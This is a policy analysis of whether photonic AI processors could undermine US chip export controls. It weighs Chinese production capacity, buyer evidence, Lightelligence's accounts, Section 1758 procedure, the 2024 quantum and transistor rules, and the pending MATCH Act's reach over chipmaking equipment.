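The best-known Chinese photonics factory belongs to CHIPX, the integrated photonics centre of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In June 2025, CHIPX announced a production line for chips made from thin films of lithium niobate, a crystal that can modulate light very quickly. The line can process 12,000 six-inch wafers a year, more than similar lines in Europe, but MERICS classes it as a research line. The university's pilot factory is in Wuxi, according to the trade publication All About Industries.

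Such a line could supply roughly as much AI computing as 10,000 to 20,000 H100s, assuming every core worked and no wafer space went to waste. A six-inch wafer has an area of about 17,700 square millimetres, and Lightmatter's processor uses four photonic cores of 350 square millimetres each, so a wafer has room for at most 12 or 13 sets. At that rate, 12,000 wafers would yield cores for about 150,000 processors. Each processor has a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,048, or twice that if Lightmatter counts a multiply-accumulate as one operation rather than two.

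That is 1% or 2% of the nearly one million H200s that American policy might let Chinese buyers acquire. Lightmatter did not design its cores for this line, and a better design might do more with the same area, but actual yield would be well below perfect. The line would need to grow many times over before it supplied enough AI computing to matter to the controls, although the wafer figure has attracted attention as a sign of industrial strength.

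The line will also probably make components rather than processors. All About Industries describes its output as high-speed chips, which state media praised as high-quality optical components. Chinese manufacturers have around 42% of the world's capacity in thin-film lithium niobate but only about 4% of the market for the fastest laser chips. Both figures concern components, so neither measures progress on processors.

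### Ranking the evidence from buyers

Evidence from buyers gets stronger as they commit more. A paid pilot is weak evidence, because a company that spends billions on GPUs can buy a few experimental cards out of curiosity or to strengthen its position in negotiations with Nvidia.

Lightelligence has paying customers for its processors. It sold 18.5 million yuan of optical computing products in the first half of 2026, up from 2.7 million a year earlier. In 2025, slightly more than half of its computing revenue came from customers building AI infrastructure, and the rest came from scientific research.

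The uses the company describes are modest. In July 2026 it launched LightCube, a compact machine built around PACE 2. The first one controls access to the company's offices for several hundred employees, and the next planned use is running AI models that help its engineers design chips. Running a door system every day is better evidence of reliability than a laboratory demonstration, but it puts very little load on a processor. The company has also signed partnership agreements with internet firms, financial institutions and operators of computing infrastructure to explore other uses. These agreements are weaker evidence than a pilot because they need not commit anyone to buy anything.

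Software support from a buyer is more telling. AI developers write their models in general frameworks such as PyTorch, and a compiler translates each model for a particular processor. Shanghai Xizhi Technology says its software is compatible with the main frameworks, but every hardware company has to provide this. The signpost would be a cloud company assigning its own engineers to keep new models running well on a photonic processor, which it would be unlikely to do for a card it expected to discard.

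Photonics seems far from that point. In 2026, Lightelligence supplied its evaluation hardware and a simulator for a student contest that drew 150 teams from more than 60 universities. The contest is a sensible way to train programmers for this hardware, but it also suggests that there are few of them so far.

An independent benchmark result would be stronger evidence than a pilot or a software project. MLPerf, a set of standard tests for AI hardware, is an obvious candidate because it compares complete systems on the same models under common rules. For a photonic processor, the result should cover a large language model and report accuracy, speed and total electricity use, including that of the lasers and the host computer. A good score on image recognition would add little to what PACE and Lightmatter's processor have already done. Analysts should also check which tests a company chose not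 to enter.

**Orders and revenue.** Repeat orders are normally a better signpost than benchmarks because the buyer has already tried the product at its own expense. They are less reliable in China, where buyers face official pressure to choose domestic chips.

Revenue is also a better measure of adoption than a large first order that has not yet been delivered. POET Technologies (2026), a Canadian maker of optical engines for data-centre links, announced an initial $50 million order from Lumilens and said the order could grow to more than $500 million over five years. POET's revenue in the same quarter was $569,925, and at that rate it would take about 22 years to deliver the first order. The company plans to raise production in the second half of 2026, so the order may turn into sales much sooner.

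The share of hyperscalers' capital spending that goes to alternative processors is the hardest sign to fake. A company can announce a pilot at little risk, but moving 5% of its accelerator budget from GPUs to photonics would endanger its services if the machines failed. Hyperscalers rarely break down their spending this way, and much of the warning period has gone by the time the share reaches several per cent, so analysts have to rely on suppliers' sales instead.

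### What Lightelligence's accounts reveal

Lightelligence is useful to watch because its accounts separate processors from interconnects:

| | Interconnects (million yuan) | Computing (million yuan) | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 0 | 38.2 | 100% |
| **2024** | 47.0 | 13.2 | 22% |
| **2025** | 84.3 | 22.1 | 21% |
| **First half of 2026** | 60.7 | 19.1 | 24% |

Lightelligence began in optical computing, and most of its 2023 revenue came from development work for researchers and other companies. It then found a much larger market in optical interconnects. The title of Caixin Global's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) describes the business more accurately than the many headlines about optical computing. Computing revenue quadrupled year over year in the first half of 2026, but interconnect revenue grew almost as fast, so the split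 between them hardly changed.

Investors were far more excited than these figures warrant. Lightelligence's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 28 April 2026. *Lightelligence jumps 383% on Hong Kong debut* (Li, 2026) reports that they closed that day at HK$886, up from an offer price of HK$183.2. That valued the company at about HK$81.5 billion ($10.4 billion), or roughly 700 times its 2025 revenue. The listing raised HK$2.38 billion after costs, about 70% of which is meant to fund five years of research and development on both interconnects and computing.

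A high share price is poor evidence that a shift is coming, though it can help cause one by letting a company pay for expensive prototypes. The exchange still classes Lightelligence as "pre-commercial", meaning its revenue is below the normal requirement for this kind of technology listing. The company spent 350 million yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than four times its revenue. Of its reported loss of 3.26 billion yuan, 2.92 billion was an accounting change in the value of investors' shares and used no cash.

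Lightelligence has also given investors a market forecast by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which analysts can use as a benchmark. Frost & Sullivan projects that Chinese sales of optical computing products will grow 87% a year, from 63.7 million yuan in 2025 to about 1.46 billion in 2030. Optical chips' share of China's AI inference chips would rise from under 0.5% in 2025 to 20% in 2040. Lightelligence expects optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale only after about 2035.

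At that growth rate, the Chinese market would be worth about 119 million yuan in 2026. Lightelligence had about 35% of the market in 2025, so it would need about 41 million yuan of computing revenue in 2026 to keep pace. It earned 19.1 million in the first half. If the second half is similar, the total will be about 38 million, close to what it needs. In 2025, however, it made almost four-fifths of its computing revenue in the second half. If that happens again, the 2026 total would be about 91 million.

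The annual results should therefore be a better signpost than the interim ones. A total near 40 million yuan would fit a forecast in which photonic processors stay marginal until the 2030s. A total near 90 million would exceed that forecast, though it would still be tiny, and the next question would be whether data centres or laboratories bought the cards. A company about to sell shares had little reason to show investors a pessimistic forecast, so any result above it would be more noteworthy.

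### Why most photonics news is a false alarm

Buyers spend far more on optical links than on optical computing. Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese manufacturer, sold 41.36 billion yuan of optical transceivers in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Zhongji Innolight’s H1 2026 net profit surges 2.4 times* (2026). That is about 2,200 times Lightelligence's computing revenue. Innolight ships large volumes to most of the world's leading cloud companies, and about 95% of its revenue comes from outside mainland China.

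The hyperscalers buy these products because copper wires can no longer keep up with their GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* explains that at the newest data rates, ordinary copper cables become impractical beyond a metre or two. Nvidia has reportedly committed $4 billion to suppliers including Coherent, an American maker of optical components. Since Nvidia sells GPUs, it is spending this money to connect more of them rather than to replace them.

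The same is true of the new link designs reaching cloud companies. Shanghai Xizhi Technology reports that leading Chinese cloud providers are testing and deploying near-packaged optics, in which the optical parts sit a short distance from the processor. It also reports that foreign providers are assessing the technology through their suppliers. An analyst who searched for "hyperscaler" and "photonics" would find these projects long before any order for photonic processors.

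Optical links do matter to the controls in another way, because they can make weaker Chinese GPUs more useful. In Jiemian's *Lightelligence jumps on Hong Kong debut as investors eye optical computing*, Lightelligence's founder, Yichen Shen, says that matching Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, could take a cluster of more than 500 Chinese GPUs. In July 2026 his company announced a cluster of several thousand GPUs that uses its optical switches. According to All About Industries, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has described a similar strategy of using "computing in networks" to make up for weaker individual chips.

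But a buyer who follows this strategy needs about seven Chinese GPUs in place of each Nvidia GPU. As long as those GPUs come from SMIC's most advanced lines, better links increase demand for the capacity that the equipment controls restrict. That would change only if clusters of 28 nm processors became competitive, so an interconnect order should count as a signpost only if there is also evidence about the processors it will connect.

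Share prices and trade disputes also produce false alarms. Longport reports that amid enthusiasm for optical chips, the Chinese company Yuanjie Semiconductor traded at 473 times its earnings in April 2026. In August the US Federal Communications Commission was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models, and share prices across the industry jumped or fell. Such news can affect the cost of GPU clusters in both the US and China, but it is not directly connected to photonic processors.

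### The Shanghai laboratory

The Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems opened at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in June 2026. Its opening is news about computing, unlike most photonics news. According to The Next Web, the university and Lightelligence run the lab together, and it covers chip designs, optical components, algorithms and commercial uses. Shanghai officials say they coordinated money from several science programmes to support it.

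Its director, Zou Weiwen, gives good reasons not to treat the opening as a breakthrough. He says that scientific problems keep photonic chips below their theoretical performance, and that mature software and algorithms that can use the hardware efficiently are lacking. This is candid, given that his laboratory depends on public support. The Next Web concludes that photonic computing remains far from ready for production.

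A government founds a laboratory like this when it thinks a technology is promising but unfinished. The opening shows official interest, which earlier five-year plans had already made clear. It also isn't independent of the other Chinese signposts, because the same university runs the lithium niobate line, and the same company makes the PACE processors and raised money on the stock exchange.

The laboratory's later output could be more informative. Software that outside developers adopt would address the weakness Zou describes, and a published test of PACE 3 on a large language model would be stronger evidence than an opening ceremony.

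### A shift that neither signpost would catch

TSMC has no large orders for photonic processors and American cloud companies are not buying them, but this doesn't show that nothing is happening, because a shift that began in China might appear in neither place. Lightelligence earns almost all its revenue in China and now uses Chinese foundries. If PACE 3 succeeded, its makers, suppliers and first customers could all be Chinese. Innolight's transceivers are the easiest part of the photonics industry to follow, since most of them go abroad, but they are also the part least relevant to a hardware shift.

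Chinese demand might also arrive quickly. The Next Web mentions a reported plan to spend $295 billion on a national network of data centres that would run largely on domestic chips by 2028. Officials running such a programme could order photonic processors for strategic reasons before the processors made commercial sense. Such an order would look like a false alarm at first, but the money and operating experience might help the manufacturer improve the next version.

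Lightelligence's stock-exchange filings partly make up for the poor visibility. They report computing revenue and the progress of PACE 3, and the company planned to send engineering samples to customers in the first half of 2027. PACE 3 is due to have a 256 × 256 matrix, which would hold as many weights as all four of Lightmatter's cores, and Lightelligence is designing it to run large language models on several linked cards. The estimate should rise if the samples arrive on time and customers order more. Late samples should lower it only a little, since delays are common even for chips that eventually succeed.

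Analysts can't use filings to track companies that have no outside shareholders. A state laboratory or a private firm such as Huawei could develop a processor without publishing its sales, and the first public sign might be a data centre that offers more computing than its known GPUs could provide. Analysts could look for such gaps by comparing the services Chinese cloud companies sell with estimates of chip imports, smuggling and SMIC's production. These estimates are rough, so only a large gap would stand out, and more efficient algorithms or hidden stocks of GPUs would usually be more likely explanations than a new processor.

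A rise in China's laser imports would most likely mean that Chinese companies were building more optical links. It is also a possible sign of photonic processors, because China has a small share of the market for the fastest laser chips. But transceivers use those chips too, and a photonic processor may not need them if its modulators do the fast switching.

A reading of both signposts at the end of 2026 gives little reason to think that a shift is under way:

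| Signpost | Present reading | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Design kits and prototypes** | PACE 3's optical chip has returned from the fab. Tests of the full system come next. | A complete PACE 3 works, with electronics from a mature Chinese process. |
| **Qualified process** | Foundries make optical links reliably. The CHIPX line is still for research. | A foundry reports steady yields on photonic chips with tens of thousands of components. |
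| **Volume wafer starts** | Lightelligence's mass production is for interconnects. | An older fab starts thousands of wafers a month for processors. |
| **Paid pilots** | Lightelligence sold 18.5 million yuan of computing products in six months. | A large cloud company pays to run a language model for real users. |
| **Software support** | Zou says mature software is missing. | A cloud company's own engineers maintain software for a photonic processor. |
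| **Independent benchmark** | No confirmed result shows a photonic system competing on a large language model. | A full system matches current GPUs on cost and accuracy under MLPerf or similar rules. |
| **Repeat orders** | PACE 2 sales are growing, but from a very low base. | A data-centre operator reorders in quantity, and its running costs justify the purchase. |
| **Share of spending** | Optical chips made up under 0.5% of China's AI inference chips in 2025. | The share passes 1% well before 2030, or Lightelligence's computing sales grow much faster than the market forecast. |
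| **Unexplained computing in China** | Conventional chips, rented access and smuggling account for the known supply. | Chinese services persistently exceed what those sources could support. |

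## Controlling technologies before they are sold: Section 1758 and the 2024 quantum and transistor rules

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) sets out a process for controlling technologies that matter to national security but are not yet on the control lists. US officials can use it before anyone has a product to sell. If they wait for large orders of photonic processors before restricting them, they will act late. Since 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted quantum computers and a new type of transistor at an early stage, but a photonic AI processor would be harder to control than either.

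### How Section 1758 works

ECRA is the general law behind American controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes it as broad authority for the President that, unlike earlier export control laws, never expires. Section 1758, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, adds a duty to look for new technologies. The process has five steps:

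1. **Identification.** The President leads a standing process with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. They look for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing lists do not already cover. They draw on public information, intelligence, foreign investment cases and the Bureau's advisory committees.
2. **Three factors.** Officials consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control might affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad.
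3. **Public comment.** The process must include a period in which companies, researchers and others can respond.
4. **Control.** Commerce must then set appropriate controls. At a minimum, it has to require a licence for exports to countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. It can start with an interim control, for example by informing a single company that it needs a licence.
5. **Multilateral adoption.** The State Department must propose the technology to the relevant international export-control group. If the group has not adopted it after three years, American officials can decide whether to continue alone.

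The law doesn't define "essential" or set a threshold for the three factors. Officials must consider how effective a control is likely to be, but they may impose it even if they expect it to achieve little.

Commerce also need not require a licence when an American company hires a foreign manufacturer, as long as the manufacturer may use the company's technology only to fill the order. This would matter to a photonics start-up that sends its designs to a foundry abroad.

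Identifying a technology under Section 1758 also makes it a "critical technology" for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, as the Bureau noted in a May 2022 proposal to amend the Export Administration Regulations. The committee reviews foreign stakes in American companies, so a designation could bring a Chinese investment in an American photonics company under closer scrutiny even if the export control did little.

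### A slow start

In November 2018, three months after ECRA became law, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) asked for comments on 14 categories of technology, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. Four of them touched computing hardware directly:

- Artificial intelligence, which included "AI chipsets".
- Microprocessors, including memory stacked on a chip.
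- Advanced computing, with "memory-centric logic" as its only example.
- Quantum technology, including quantum computers.

The notice did not name photonic or optical computing, but its categories were only examples. A photonic processor for neural networks could reasonably count as an AI chipset, and "memory-centric logic" fairly describes some in-memory processors. So in 2018 the Bureau was already considering categories that could cover some of the relevant hardware. It also asked how mature a technology should be before officials consider controlling it, which is the main difficulty in deciding whether to control photonics.

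The Bureau sought comments on foundational technologies in August 2020. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then criticised Commerce for not yet implementing the 2018 law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. The Commission thought the law required lists of both emerging and foundational technologies.

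The Bureau gave a different account in its May 2022 proposal. It said it had published numerous rules adding individual technologies under Section 1758 without defining "emerging" or "foundational", but admitted that choosing between the labels had sometimes delayed controls. The proposal concerned four marine toxins that were hard to label because they occur in nature, but the methods for making and purifying them are new. The Bureau decided to stop distinguishing between emerging and foundational technologies and call them all "Section 1758 technologies".

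Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) applied the new label to two semiconductor materials, software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs), and pressure gain combustion, a way of burning fuel more efficiently in gas turbines. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, had agreed in December 2021 to control all four technologies, according to the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine* (2022).

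The combustion technology is a useful precedent for photonics because the Bureau had found no engine in production that used it. Section 1758 can evidently apply to a technology before a commercial product exists. However, the case for controlling this one was unusually clear, because it could raise a turbine's efficiency by more than 10%, which would let military aircraft stay in the air longer, and the United States already controlled its use in rockets and military engines.

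Public comment can challenge the reasoning behind a control. In September 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) requested comments on automated machines that make peptides, the short chains of amino acids found in some toxins. It received five, according to National Law Review. One argued that the machines were not a practical way to make toxins, with one minor exception. A similar notice on photonic processors might also attract few independent experts, since most people who know the field work for companies or laboratories with a stake in the outcome.

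The first dedicated controls on quantum computing came almost six years after the 2018 notice. If controls on photonic computing took as long, a notice published today would lead to a rule in late 2032.

### What the 2024 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) took effect on 6 September 2024, the day it was published. It added 18 entries to the control list. Most concern quantum computers and advanced chipmaking, and a few concern metal 3D printers and coatings for engine parts.

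**Quantum computers.** A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Qubits are fragile, and operations on them often go wrong. The rule therefore sets thresholds that combine the number of working physical qubits with the average error rate of the controlled-NOT gate, a basic operation on two qubits:

| Physical qubits | Controlled if errors per 10,000 operations are at or below |
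|---|---|
| 34–99 | 1 |
| 100–199 | 10 |
| 200–349 | 20 |
| 350–499 | 30 |
| 500–699 | 40 |
| 700–1,099 | 50 |
| 1,100–1,999 | 60 |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

Error rates matter because errors accumulate. With one error per 10,000 operations, a program of 1,000 operations has about a 90% chance of finishing without an error. With 60 errors per 10,000, the chance is about 0.2%. Larger machines can tolerate more errors because they have spare qubits to detect and correct them, so the permitted error rate rises with size.

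The steps between the rows are abrupt. A machine with 99 qubits and five errors per 10,000 operations is not covered, but adding one qubit of the same quality would bring it under the controls. The Bureau justified the lowest threshold by predicting that a "near-term generation" of machines would reach 34 qubits at the specified error rate, and judging that this would show a high level of sophistication. It gave no calculation for setting the threshold at 34 rather than 30 or 50.

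The entry applies whether the qubits are superconducting circuits, trapped ions or particles of light, and it expressly includes photonic qubit chips. It excludes quantum annealing machines. So the Bureau already controls one kind of photonic computer, using a measure that doesn't depend on the type of hardware. That measure can't be applied to photonic AI processors because they have no qubits.

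**Equipment for quantum computers.** Many quantum computers work only at temperatures close to absolute zero. The rule controls cooling systems that can remove at least 600 milliwatts of heat at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours. Builders of large machines tend to use more powerful coolers than basic researchers do, but the Bureau conceded that the distinction "is not clear-cut".

The rule also covers CMOS chips designed to work at 4.5 kelvin or below. Ordinary CMOS chips generally stop working below about −40 °C, so engineers place the control electronics outside the refrigerator and run cables to the qubits. The number of cables makes it hard to add qubits, and chips that work in the cold would remove this obstacle. The rule also controls cryogenic wafer probers, which speed up development by letting engineers test many quantum devices at low temperature before cutting up the wafer.

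In a gate-all-around field-effect transistor (GAAFET), the gate surrounds the channel completely and so controls the current better than the gate of a FinFET. In its 2022 rule, the Bureau called gate-all-around designs key to reaching 3 nm and below. That rule covered design software, and the 2024 rule added the technology a fab needs to develop or manufacture the transistors. This includes "process recipes", the settings for each manufacturing step, but not chip layouts or the knowledge needed to maintain the machines. The Bureau also tightened controls on the etching machines that GAAFET production requires and on masks for EUV lithography.

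In the rule, the Bureau removed the control list's entry for "neural network integrated circuits" because 3A090 now covers chips for machine learning. But 3A090 refers to "digital processing units", which a photonic or analog chip may not have. The old entry's heading had no such limit, so the removal may have slightly widened the gap for unusual AI chips.

### Allies and foreign researchers

Exporters need a licence to send the newly controlled items to any country. The Bureau presumes that it will approve applications to export to a group of partner countries and refuse those for China, Russia and other countries of concern. It judges the rest case by case.

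The rule created an exception, called Implemented Export Controls, that lets companies send an item without a licence to countries that control the same item in the same way. This gives other governments a commercial reason to adopt equivalent controls. The first countries to qualify were Australia, Japan and close Western European allies, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*. The Bureau keeps the list of eligible countries on its website and planned to extend it as more governments adopted the controls.

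Ward, Townsend and Lo (2024), in *Sweeping Changes in US Export Controls*, suggest that the exception may mark a shift from the traditional multilateral groups to smaller groups of like-minded countries. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so any proposal aimed at Russia or its partners can easily fail. A smaller group can act sooner, but companies in countries outside it remain free to sell.

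American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export, and it can affect a laboratory more than restrictions on its sales. The 2024 rule handles it differently in the two fields:

- **GAAFETs.** Chinese and other affected employees who were already in their jobs on 6 September 2024 can keep working with the technology, and their employers must report on them every year. A company that hires somebody from one of these countries later needs a licence.
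- **Quantum computers.** A general licence covers new employees as well as existing ones. Their employers must report annually and tell the Bureau within 30 days if an employee leaves. The Bureau can still demand a licence for an individual who worries it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security was lenient on quantum technology because temporary residents receive more than half of the relevant degrees awarded in the United States. It thought requiring licences for researchers from the affected countries would be "devastating" to progress. Companies and academics had called the shortage of skilled people one of the field's biggest obstacles, and the Bureau had heard that jobs abroad were becoming more attractive.

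The Bureau of Industry and Security still asked what would happen if it withdrew the general licence, including how many staff would need individual licences and whether companies would move research or manufacturing elsewhere. It said in a press release that it wanted the final rules to reflect "broad industry and public input". A further final rule under the same title appeared on 27 December 2024, according to FR Tracker (2024).

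### Whether the Bureau needed Section 1758

The Bureau appears to have issued the 2024 rule under its general authority. It expressly designated the four items in its 2022 rule as Section 1758 technologies, but did not do the same for quantum computers or GAAFET manufacturing in 2024. The 2024 rule cites ECRA as a whole as its legal basis and Section 1758 only for the duty to seek multilateral adoption.

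That citation leaves some room for doubt. The duty applies to technologies identified through the Section 1758 process, so the Bureau may have thought these technologies qualified without saying so. The general statement of legal authority doesn't resolve this, because the 2022 rule contains the same wording.

The difference has had little effect on how quickly the Bureau can act, because another part of ECRA exempts the Bureau's rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for comments. Both rules were interim final rules, which the Bureau adopted before inviting comments, although in 2022 it delayed the software control by 60 days on the advice of its technical committees. If officials wanted to control a photonic processor urgently, they could use the general authority without first completing the Section 1758 process, but they would still need answers to that section's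 three questions for the control to work.

### Why transistors were easier than quantum computers

The Bureau knew what it was controlling with GAAFETs, because they were the next step in an established industry and few companies could make them. Samsung announced the start of production in June 2022, two months before the Bureau restricted the design software. The Bureau noted that companies already protect semiconductor technology with restricted access, staff vetting and confidentiality agreements, so the control reinforced secrecy that companies wanted anyway.

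The definition was also fairly simple, since a transistor's gate either surrounds the channel or does not. Design software was harder to define because the same program can serve several kinds of transistor. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security had to ask industry which features were specific to GAAFETs.

Quantum computing had none of these advantages. Universities, start-ups, large companies and national laboratories around the world were contributing to it, and they borrowed freely from one another. Engineers had not settled on one kind of qubit. The machines had little commercial use, so exporters lost few sales to controls, but the Bureau had no established market to help it decide which machines mattered. Its thresholds are partly a forecast of which combinations of size and accuracy will be dangerous.

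The quantum rule covers specialised equipment that many large quantum computers need, such as very powerful coolers. Restricting the coolers could slow a builder down even if the 34-qubit threshold is wrong. A photonic rule would lack this advantage. The rules themselves contain no evidence of how much either control has slowed China.

### A trial application to photonics

If officials began the Section 1758 process for photonic AI processors in December 2026, they would first have to argue that the technology is essential to national security. The combustion precedent means they could do this without a commercial product, but they would need a convincing account of what the technology could do. That account would rest on forecasts, because no photonic system has independently matched GPUs on a large language model.

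**Foreign development.** China is already strong in this field, both in research and in products such as Lightelligence's computing cards. A control works best when the target country lacks the technology, as China did with leading-edge transistors.

The effect on American development depends on how broadly officials write the rule. Optical links use many of the same components as photonic processors, so a rule on components could hurt American suppliers to ordinary data centres, and restrictions on photonic production equipment would have an even wider effect. A rule limited to complete processors and the know-how behind them would do much less damage. For foreign researchers, officials could also copy the quantum rule and ask for reports rather than licences.

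Even a narrow rule needs a threshold, and the quantum rule is a reasonable template because it combines size with quality. A photonic rule could count a processor's speed only if the complete system kept, say, 95% of a digital chip's accuracy on a standard language model. ACCEL, the Tsinghua vision chip, would then fall outside the rule because it can't run such a model. Lightmatter's processor is a less clear case because it can run BERT, but BERT is an early and fairly small language model. This test would avoid arguments about the bit length of a light beam, but officials would have to update the language model regularly, and a maker could tune its product to fail.

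**Likely effectiveness** is the weakest part of the case. The United States could stop Lightmatter from sharing its methods for keeping about a million photonic elements stable, which are probably the closest equivalent to a GAAFET process recipe, but it could not stop Lightelligence from developing its own. There is also no obvious piece of equipment that every photonic processor needs and only a few friendly countries can supply.

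The process would therefore probably stall at identification, before licence details were decided, because officials would currently struggle to show that the technology is essential. An independent test on a large language model could change that, but if the successful machine were Chinese, it would also show that an American export control had come too late.

Section 1758 would be more useful if an American company made the breakthrough. Officials could immediately tell that company it needed a licence, then consult the public and ask allies with photonics industries, such as the Netherlands and Belgium, to adopt the same control. That might keep the design out of China for a while. But a breakthrough in China would threaten the existing controls most directly, and Section 1758 would then offer little beyond a formal reason to study the technology.

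## The cost of extending controls to mature-node and photonic equipment

A government that cannot stop China from designing photonic processors could try to deny China the machines that make them. The MATCH Act, which Congress is close to passing, would restrict many more chipmaking machines than current rules do. Its sponsors mainly worry about conventional AI chips such as Huawei's, and most of the bill's benefits and drawbacks concern those chips. The bill would be a much weaker hedge against a hardware shift, because a photonic production line can operate without the machines that the bill most clearly restricts.

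### What a photonic line has to buy

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in a single pass is roughly:

R = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide an angle of light the lens can collect. The factor k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in demanding mass production. A dry DUV machine, which has air between the lens and the wafer, can print features as small as about 62 nm with 193 nm light and an NA of 0.93. Immersion replaces the air with water and raises the NA to 1.35, which lowers the limit to about 43 nm.

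The channels that carry light in a silicon photonic chip are usually 400 to 500 nm wide, with gaps of 100 to 200 nm where two channels exchange light. Dry lithography machines can print these easily. Some foundries use immersion machines anyway because they print smoother edges, which lose less light.

The electronics can require more advanced lithography machines. Chipmakers developed their 180 nm processes on machines that use 248 nm light and their 90 nm processes on dry 193 nm machines, but they need immersion machines for the finest layers of a 28 nm chip. The control chip of Lightelligence's PACE therefore requires an immersion machine, but the electronic half of ACCEL, the Tsinghua vision chip, does not.

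| What the line needs | Main suppliers | Who else uses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Dry DUV lithography** | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | Almost every chip factory |
| **Immersion DUV lithography** | ASML, with a small share for Nikon | Factories at about 45 nm and below |
| **Etching and deposition** | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), AMEC and Naura (China) | Every chip factory |
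| **Lithium niobate films** | NanoLN (China) | Makers of fast modulators |
| **Indium phosphide** | Wafers from Sumitomo Electric (Japan) and AXT (a US company that manufactures in China), growth machines from Aixtron (Germany) and Veeco (US) | Makers of lasers and light detectors |
| **Optical assembly** | ficonTEC (Germany) and ASMPT (Singapore) | Makers of optical transceivers |
| **Optical testing** | FormFactor and Keysight (US) | Makers of transceivers and many other chips |

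Few production lines need everything in the table. A silicon photonics company can buy finished lasers rather than make them, and only some designs use lithium niobate. An analog in-memory computing line is an ordinary CMOS line with extra etching and deposition steps for the memory cells.

A control on dry DUV, etching or deposition would therefore hit factories that make chips for cars and washing machines. A control on the specialised items would mostly hit companies that make lasers and transceivers, and China is already strong in some of these items. NanoLN is based in Jinan, and the Chinese company RoboTechnik bought ficonTEC in 2025.

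### The MATCH Act in December 2026

The MATCH Act, which is not yet law, is meant to bring Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval the act needed agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed little, but congressional leaders had not yet published the final text.

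Two versions of the bill from April show what it might contain: the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate text | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for allies** | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
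| **Companies whose fabs lose supplies and servicing** | SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, all Chinese toolmakers, and their partners | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and all Chinese toolmakers |
| **Expiry** | None | After five years |

Both texts also cover any other Chinese company's fab that makes advanced-node chips.

The bill would impose countrywide controls on certain machines, so officials would normally block shipments of them to China. The Senate text names all immersion DUV machines, and the House text covers them through the control list. Fabs that foreign companies already own and run in China would be exempt.

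The bill would go much further for the listed fabs, blocking almost any equipment or part that contains American technology. Both versions define servicing to include training, software updates and advice over the phone.

American diplomats would first ask allies to adopt matching rules. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself by claiming jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain any American parts. ASML's light sources, for example, come from Cymer, its subsidiary in California. The Senate text, but not the House text, would require officials to certify beforehand that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would harm national security.

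It is uncertain which deadline will survive. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X that opposes the measure, says the Senate's amendment to the defence bill kept the 150-day deadline. Hindustan Times reports that allies would have eight months, which matches either the House deadline or the Senate deadline with its full extension. If the president signed the bill at the end of December, 150 days would run out at the end of May 2027 and 240 days at the end of August.

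### Would it stop production at 90 to 180 nm?

The countrywide limit on immersion machines would make it harder for SMIC to expand production of advanced CMOS, but it probably wouldn't stop most Chinese companies from buying dry machines for a photonic line or for 180 nm electronics.

Extending controls to mature-node equipment would also do little to limit the supply of 28 nm electronics for photonic processors. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, according to Hindustan Times, and it can keep its existing machines. Photonic processors could grow enormously from today's tiny sales before they needed a noticeable share of that capacity.

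Three less obvious provisions could reach older production, though.

**Named companies.** The limits on SMIC's fabs apply regardless of what the fabs make. The 180 nm line that made ACCEL's electronics could lose its supplies and servicing along with SMIC's 7 nm lines. The Senate text also covers any company with a joint venture or research agreement with a named firm or a Chinese toolmaker. A university photonics line could fall under the ban for testing a Chinese etching machine.

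Besides the machines it names, the bill covers any tool that China cannot yet make well enough and in large enough numbers. The Senate text sets the required quantity at 75% of demand from China and the other countries of concern. A Chinese tool is good enough if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be as willing to use it as the market leader's. Those chipmakers also use dry DUV machines for their coarser layers and would almost certainly prefer ASML's to a Chinese one, so a strict reading could cover dry DUV even though neither text names it. The quality test makes less sense for a machine that aligns optical fibres, since a maker of advanced logic chips may never have bought one.

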